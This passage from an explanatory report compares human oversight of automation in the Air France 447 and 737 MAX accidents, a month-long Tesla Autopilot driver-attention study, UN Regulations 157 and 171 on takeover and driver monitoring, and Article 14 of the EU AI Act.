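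The Christian Science Monitor's *Lessons from Air France Flight 447 Rio-to-Paris crash* notes that the stall warning also behaved erratically deep in the stall. When the measured speed became very low, the computers rejected the sensor data and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose, which was the right response, could raise the measured speed enough to restart the warning. A pilot could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake. BEA recommended reviewing how stall warnings work at very low speeds, according to Flying's *the final chapter*.

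The copilots' sidesticks didn't move together, so neither copilot could feel the other pulling. BEA lists the second copilot's late recognition of the change in flight path among the events that led to the accident. Linked sticks might have revealed the pull sooner, but we can't tell from the accident whether the second copilot would have understood that it was wrong. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the speed readings failed, when the aircraft had already stalled. Nearly three minutes remained before the crash, but nobody in the cockpit diagnosed the stall.

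The interface was only part of the problem. AVweb reports that the copilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The authorities also knew that the probes could ice up but hadn't made airlines replace them.

### The two 737 MAX accidents

A Boeing 737 also warns of a stall by touch, with a motor called a stick shaker that rattles the control column. The captain's stick shaker started during take-off on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people. The alarm was false because the left-hand sensor for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, read about 20 degrees higher than the right-hand one.

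*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigators, the NTSB, based on preliminary findings, describes what else the false sensor reading triggered. The left and right readings for speed and altitude no longer agreed, which set off further alerts. After the pilots retracted the flaps, the false reading also activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

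The pilots could override MCAS at any time with switches on the control wheel, but only temporarily. They reversed the first movement, which lasted ten seconds, but the stabiliser moved again about five seconds after they finished. Later in the flight this happened more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered every movement, though the last few only partly.

Two cutout switches offered a lasting override by disconnecting the stabiliser's electric motor. A different crew, facing the same sensor fault, had used them on the aircraft's previous flight. The captain disconnected the motor, then switched it back on, which in effect tested where the problem lay. The problem returned almost immediately, so the captain disconnected the motor again, and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight.

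On March 10, 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 also seem to have used the cutout switches after two automatic nose-down movements. But the stabiliser was still holding the nose down, and the switches had disconnected the electric control that could have raised it, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. The recorder shows two brief electric adjustments 32 seconds before impact, so someone had evidently switched the motor back on. Five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose again, and all 157 people on board died in the crash.

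Boeing had used a simulator to test how pilots would respond to such a fault, moving the stabiliser the way MCAS would. It did not simulate the sensor failure behind the movement, so the test pilots had no stick shaker and no alerts about speed or altitude. Boeing assumed, in line with guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that pilots would readily recognise the fault and follow a memorised procedure. The crews did not respond this way on any of the three flights. Aerospace America reports that the NTSB wanted tests with all possible cockpit alerts before the MAX returned to service.

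| Kind of fault | Air France 447 | 737 MAX accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Ice probably blocked the speed probes | One angle-of-attack sensor read far too high |
| Automation | Autopilot and stall protection dropped out together | MCAS relied on one sensor and acted again after each correction |
| Interface | Misleading flight director, intermittent stall warning, unlinked sticks | False stall warning and several alerts, with nothing to show their common cause |
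| Preparation | No practice for this failure at high altitude | Safety assessment relied on a quick diagnosis that crews didn't make |

A better interface could have helped more on Air France 447 than on the 737 MAX, because the Air France automation had already disconnected and recovery depended on what the pilots understood. On the 737 MAX, comparing the two angle-of-attack sensors could have kept MCAS from acting on a false reading. Clearer alerts would also have helped, but the crew would still have had to compensate for a design fault within minutes of take-off.

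### A month with Tesla's Autopilot

Pilots may go a whole career without a real stall warning, but drivers of Level 2 cars get reminders all the time. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) observed 14 people who had never used partial automation before as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The study came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

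At the time, Tesla's Level 2 system, Autopilot, monitored drivers' attention with a steering wheel sensor that measured turning force. If the sensor didn't detect the driver's hands, the car displayed a message and a flashing light, then added more insistent alerts. A driver who still didn't respond lost access to the system. Quartz reports 3,858 warnings in just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot, or about one every three miles. In roughly half of them, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect.

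Drivers typically responded in about three seconds, usually by nudging the wheel. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver. Between the first and fourth weeks, the number of initial reminders rose by 26%, while escalations fell by 64%. The fall in escalations doesn't show that drivers had become more attentive, because they were getting more reminders and had become better at ending them.

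IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that some drivers used this skill to carry on with distracting activities. They learned how long they had before the next stage and made a quick movement in time. In a companion study of Volvo's Pilot Assist, some drivers multitasked more as they got used to the system, while others were more distracted with it from the start. An earlier study, IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, raised similar concerns.

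The Autopilot reminders were only partly successful. Mueller, quoted in IoT World Today's *Study Finds Drivers Distracted by Automated Technology*, calls escalating reminders to several senses "very effective" at changing behaviour, but says better safeguards are needed to turn this into attentive driving. A wheel sensor is a poor basis for those safeguards because a driver looking at a phone can satisfy it by nudging the wheel, while a driver watching the road with a relaxed grip gets a warning.

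Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 over concerns that Autopilot's controls and warnings were too weak to prevent misuse, and issued a software update that added more alerts. In April 2024 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began examining whether the recall had worked. It found that drivers had to opt in to some of the changes and could reverse them, according to CarExpert's *study shows how new car safety tech is driving people to distraction*. Drivers who find the reminders a nuisance are presumably the most likely to leave such a safeguard off. The problem extends beyond Tesla, since CarExpert also mentions that a safety group rated 11 driver-assistance systems "poor", including Autopilot.

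### Do attention reminders prevent crashes?

The IIHS studies measured reminders, responses and distraction, and were far too small to compare crashes. If drivers crash once every 500,000 miles, roughly the US rate for police-reported crashes, we would expect 0.02 crashes in 12,000 miles.

An experiment would need about 25 million miles of driving with the better reminders, and as many with the ordinary ones, to have an 80% chance of detecting even a halving of that rate. If its drivers covered as many miles as Mueller and colleagues' participants did, each group would need about 2,400 drivers for a year. Only manufacturers and regulators can collect data on that scale.

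Regulators don't seem to have such evidence either. In January 2026, at a meeting of the UN working party that drafts rules for automated vehicles, China's representative asked whether anyone had shown that the existing driver-assistance rules were safe enough before extending them. Norway's representative raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group answered that each new version added uses and was not meant to correct safety problems in earlier ones, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). The chair of the working party said that safety data from any delegation would be welcome.

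Europe may have trouble supplying data on crashes with assisted or automated driving. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, complains in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that the EU has no central agency to monitor these crashes. In the United States, manufacturers have to report them to NHTSA, which can investigate and order recalls. But calculating a crash rate also requires the distance people drove with the system on, and interpreting that rate requires a comparison with similar roads and drivers.

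### Taking over under UN Regulation 157

Countries that apply the UN vehicle regulations use them to decide whether a new model may go on sale. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. The first version took effect in January 2021 and allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. The January 2023 version raised the limit to 130 km/h, provided the car can change lanes by itself to reach a safe stopping place.

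The regulation sets out a takeover request in stages.

| Time after the request | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| At once | Give a visual signal with sound, vibration or both; stop films and other distractions on its own screens |
| By 4 seconds | Make the request more insistent and include a haptic warning, unless the car is stationary |
| After 10 seconds or more | If the driver hasn't responded, start slowing to a stop, with hazard lights on |

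The visual signal must include a picture of hands and a steering wheel. The haptic warning may be a brief jolt of the brakes. The regulation calls the final stop a minimum risk manoeuvre, during which the car should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s². The manoeuvre may start earlier if the car or its automation has a severe failure.

For an event known in advance, such as the motorway exit, the regulation requires the car to issue the request early enough to stop before it gets there. A car that holds 130 km/h for the first 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² travels 361 metres before braking and another 163 while slowing to a stop. It therefore has to issue the request at least 524 metres before the exit, or 19 seconds before it would come to a stop.

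The car can't give that much notice of a stopped lorry it has only just detected. For driving at 130 km/h, the regulation requires sensors that reach at least 150 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in about four seconds. It therefore requires the car to be able to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle. Braking at 5 m/s² takes 130 metres, which leaves a margin of 20 metres. The driver's safety depends on the car's automatic braking, and the takeover request is for handing back control afterwards.

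Ten seconds is a reasonable minimum, because in the earlier calculation 99% of drivers responded within 9.2 seconds even when response times varied widely. Understanding the situation can take longer, and the regulation partly allows for this. If a driver takes hold of the wheel without turning it, the automation ends only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. Such a check cannot establish whether the driver has understood what they see.

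The rule against purely visual requests makes sense because drivers busy with a phone often miss them. But a car may use sound as its second channel for the first four seconds. A deaf driver looking at a phone might therefore notice nothing until the haptic warning, by which time a car at 130 km/h has travelled 144 metres. The rule on switching off screens doesn't prevent this, because it covers only the car's own screens and not the driver's phone.

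The car also has to check continually that the driver is able to respond. It needs at least two signs from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement. If it doesn't have them, it warns the driver and issues a takeover request within 15 seconds. If the driver faints, almost a minute may therefore pass before the car starts its final stop, but the automation keeps driving until then.

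### Hands and eyes under UN Regulation 171

At Level 2 the same minute would be far more dangerous, because the system may not handle what comes next. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which took effect in September 2024, requires these cars to monitor both the driver's hands and eyes. If the driver looks away, the car must respond within the times in the table.

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do |
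|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask the driver to look at the road, normally by a visual signal and one other channel |
| 8 seconds | Repeat this more strongly, with sound or a haptic signal |
| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take direct control immediately |
| 18 seconds | Begin to bring the car to a safe stop |

These limits apply above 10 km/h. A car at 130 km/h covers 181 metres before the first reminder is due and 650 metres before it has to begin to stop. A driver can look at a phone without getting a reminder for longer than the roughly four seconds that passed between the warning and the impact in the Anhui crash.

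A driver who lets go of the wheel but watches the road gets more time. The first request to hold the wheel may come after 10 seconds, a stronger one after 20 and the automatic stop after 30. It makes sense to prioritize watching the road, because a driver has to see a hazard before hands on the wheel are any use.

Drivers could still delay the system's response, as they did with Autopilot, because a look at the road can count as renewed attention after as little as 0.2 seconds, which is hardly enough to check the traffic. The regulation requires manufacturers to address repeated short glances away, for example by making drivers look back at the road for longer, but it doesn't set a limit. If a car has to stop itself more than once because the driver has stopped responding, the manufacturer must block the system for the rest of the trip.

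The driver must be able to override the steering with no more than 50 newtons of force, the amount needed to hold up 5.1 kilograms. On a wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, this produces a torque of 9.5 newton metres, more than the 7 newton metres that made a guided wheel hard to overrule in the earlier example. The limit ensures that most people can overpower the car, but not that they will find it easy or do it quickly.

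UNECE describes the driver as "in charge and responsible" at all times, but this is a legal role and doesn't show that the driver is paying attention. The regulation acknowledges that current monitoring systems can't directly assess "cognitive disengagement", which happens when someone looks at the road while thinking about something else. UNECE also expects drivers to supervise less as the automation improves, and tells manufacturers to counter this.

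### Permission to let go

The rules are nevertheless moving towards more capable Level 2 systems. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted a new version of Regulation 171 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). According to ETSC, the new version lets a car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. The driver may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but must hold it on other roads. A separate proposal would let cars leave out the hands-on request on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The working party sent it for a vote in November 2026.

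ETSC objects that the driver remains fully responsible while doing less and less of the driving, and that looking ahead doesn't prove the driver is ready. Norway's representative welcomed the stricter driver monitoring but thought hands-off driving might bring assistance too close to full automation. The earlier test with a sensor failure before a curve supports part of this concern, since only people who were already steering stayed on the road. But keeping hands on the wheel is also a weak safeguard. Drivers in Victor and colleagues' test-track study did so, and 28% still hit an object they were looking at.

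Replacing a wheel sensor with a camera that tracks the driver's gaze may therefore be an improvement for a driver who would otherwise nudge the wheel and return to a phone. But an attentive driver who lets go of the wheel needs extra time to reach it again. Only crash data could show which effect is larger.

China was still developing its own standard for these systems in January 2026. Another UN regulation, adopted in 2026, covers systems that detect driver fatigue and warn the driver, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026).

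### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to "high-risk" AI, a category that includes systems for screening job applicants and for deciding who gets public benefits. Suppliers have to design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

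As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its decisions, and to use a stop button or something similar to halt it in a safe state. The article also requires suppliers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias.

The requirement of a safe state is good, because stopping a system can leave a problem behind. The cutout switches on Ethiopian Airlines 302 stopped MCAS but left the aircraft pointing down, and an office system that halts halfway through a batch of payments could also leave someone with problems to fix. The clause on automation bias is much weaker, because people can know about a danger without acting on it. The developers who knew of security problems involving agents still often approved actions without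 close review. An interface that shows overseers which facts to check would probably help more than a warning about bias.

Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws, but the EU has to take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The Act as passed applies Article 14 to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, and to those built into regulated products such as machinery a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The later dates bind suppliers only if that proposal has become law.

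### Prescribing a signal or demanding a result

Most of the rules here combine two kinds of requirement. Some requirements specify which signal the manufacturer must use, while others specify what the person must be able to do and let the manufacturer choose the signal.

| Rule | Signal it prescribes | Result it demands |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Two channels at once, a haptic warning by 4 seconds | Enough time for a safe handover |
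| UN Regulation 171 | Requests at set times after hands or eyes leave the task | A driver who stays engaged and doesn't over-rely on the car |
| FAA rule on cockpit alerts | None in the part that NTSB quotes | Alerts that pilots can understand, even several at once |
| Article 14 of the AI Act | A stop button or equivalent | Effective oversight |

An inspector can check the timing of a prescribed signal with a stopwatch. The requirement for a second channel also has solid support, but the experiments don't show that four or five seconds is the right time for a signal. A manufacturer can also meet every deadline with reminders that drivers learn to silence, as drivers did in the Autopilot study.

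A rule that requires a result comes closer to what matters, but someone has to test for that result under realistic conditions. The FAA already required cockpit alerts to be intelligible when several came on together. Boeing's simulator tests left out the other alerts, so they couldn't show whether pilots would recognise the fault among them. A realistic test for Regulation 171 would check drivers after a month with the car, when they know how long they can ignore it.

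The UN's new regulation for self-driving cars mostly sets requirements for how well they perform. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that these cars must drive at least as well as a competent human, and that manufacturers must keep monitoring their performance after sale. The regulation is not yet in force. According to a notice by the United Nations (2026), it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of July 30, 2026.

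Regulation 171 also requires manufacturers to monitor their systems in use, which could eventually supply the missing crash data for Level 2. Its definition of a safety-critical event covers collisions that set off an airbag or injure someone badly enough to need medical help, if the system is active or on standby at the moment of impact. A crash would fall outside that definition if the driver switched the system off a second earlier, even if the system's steering had led to the crash.
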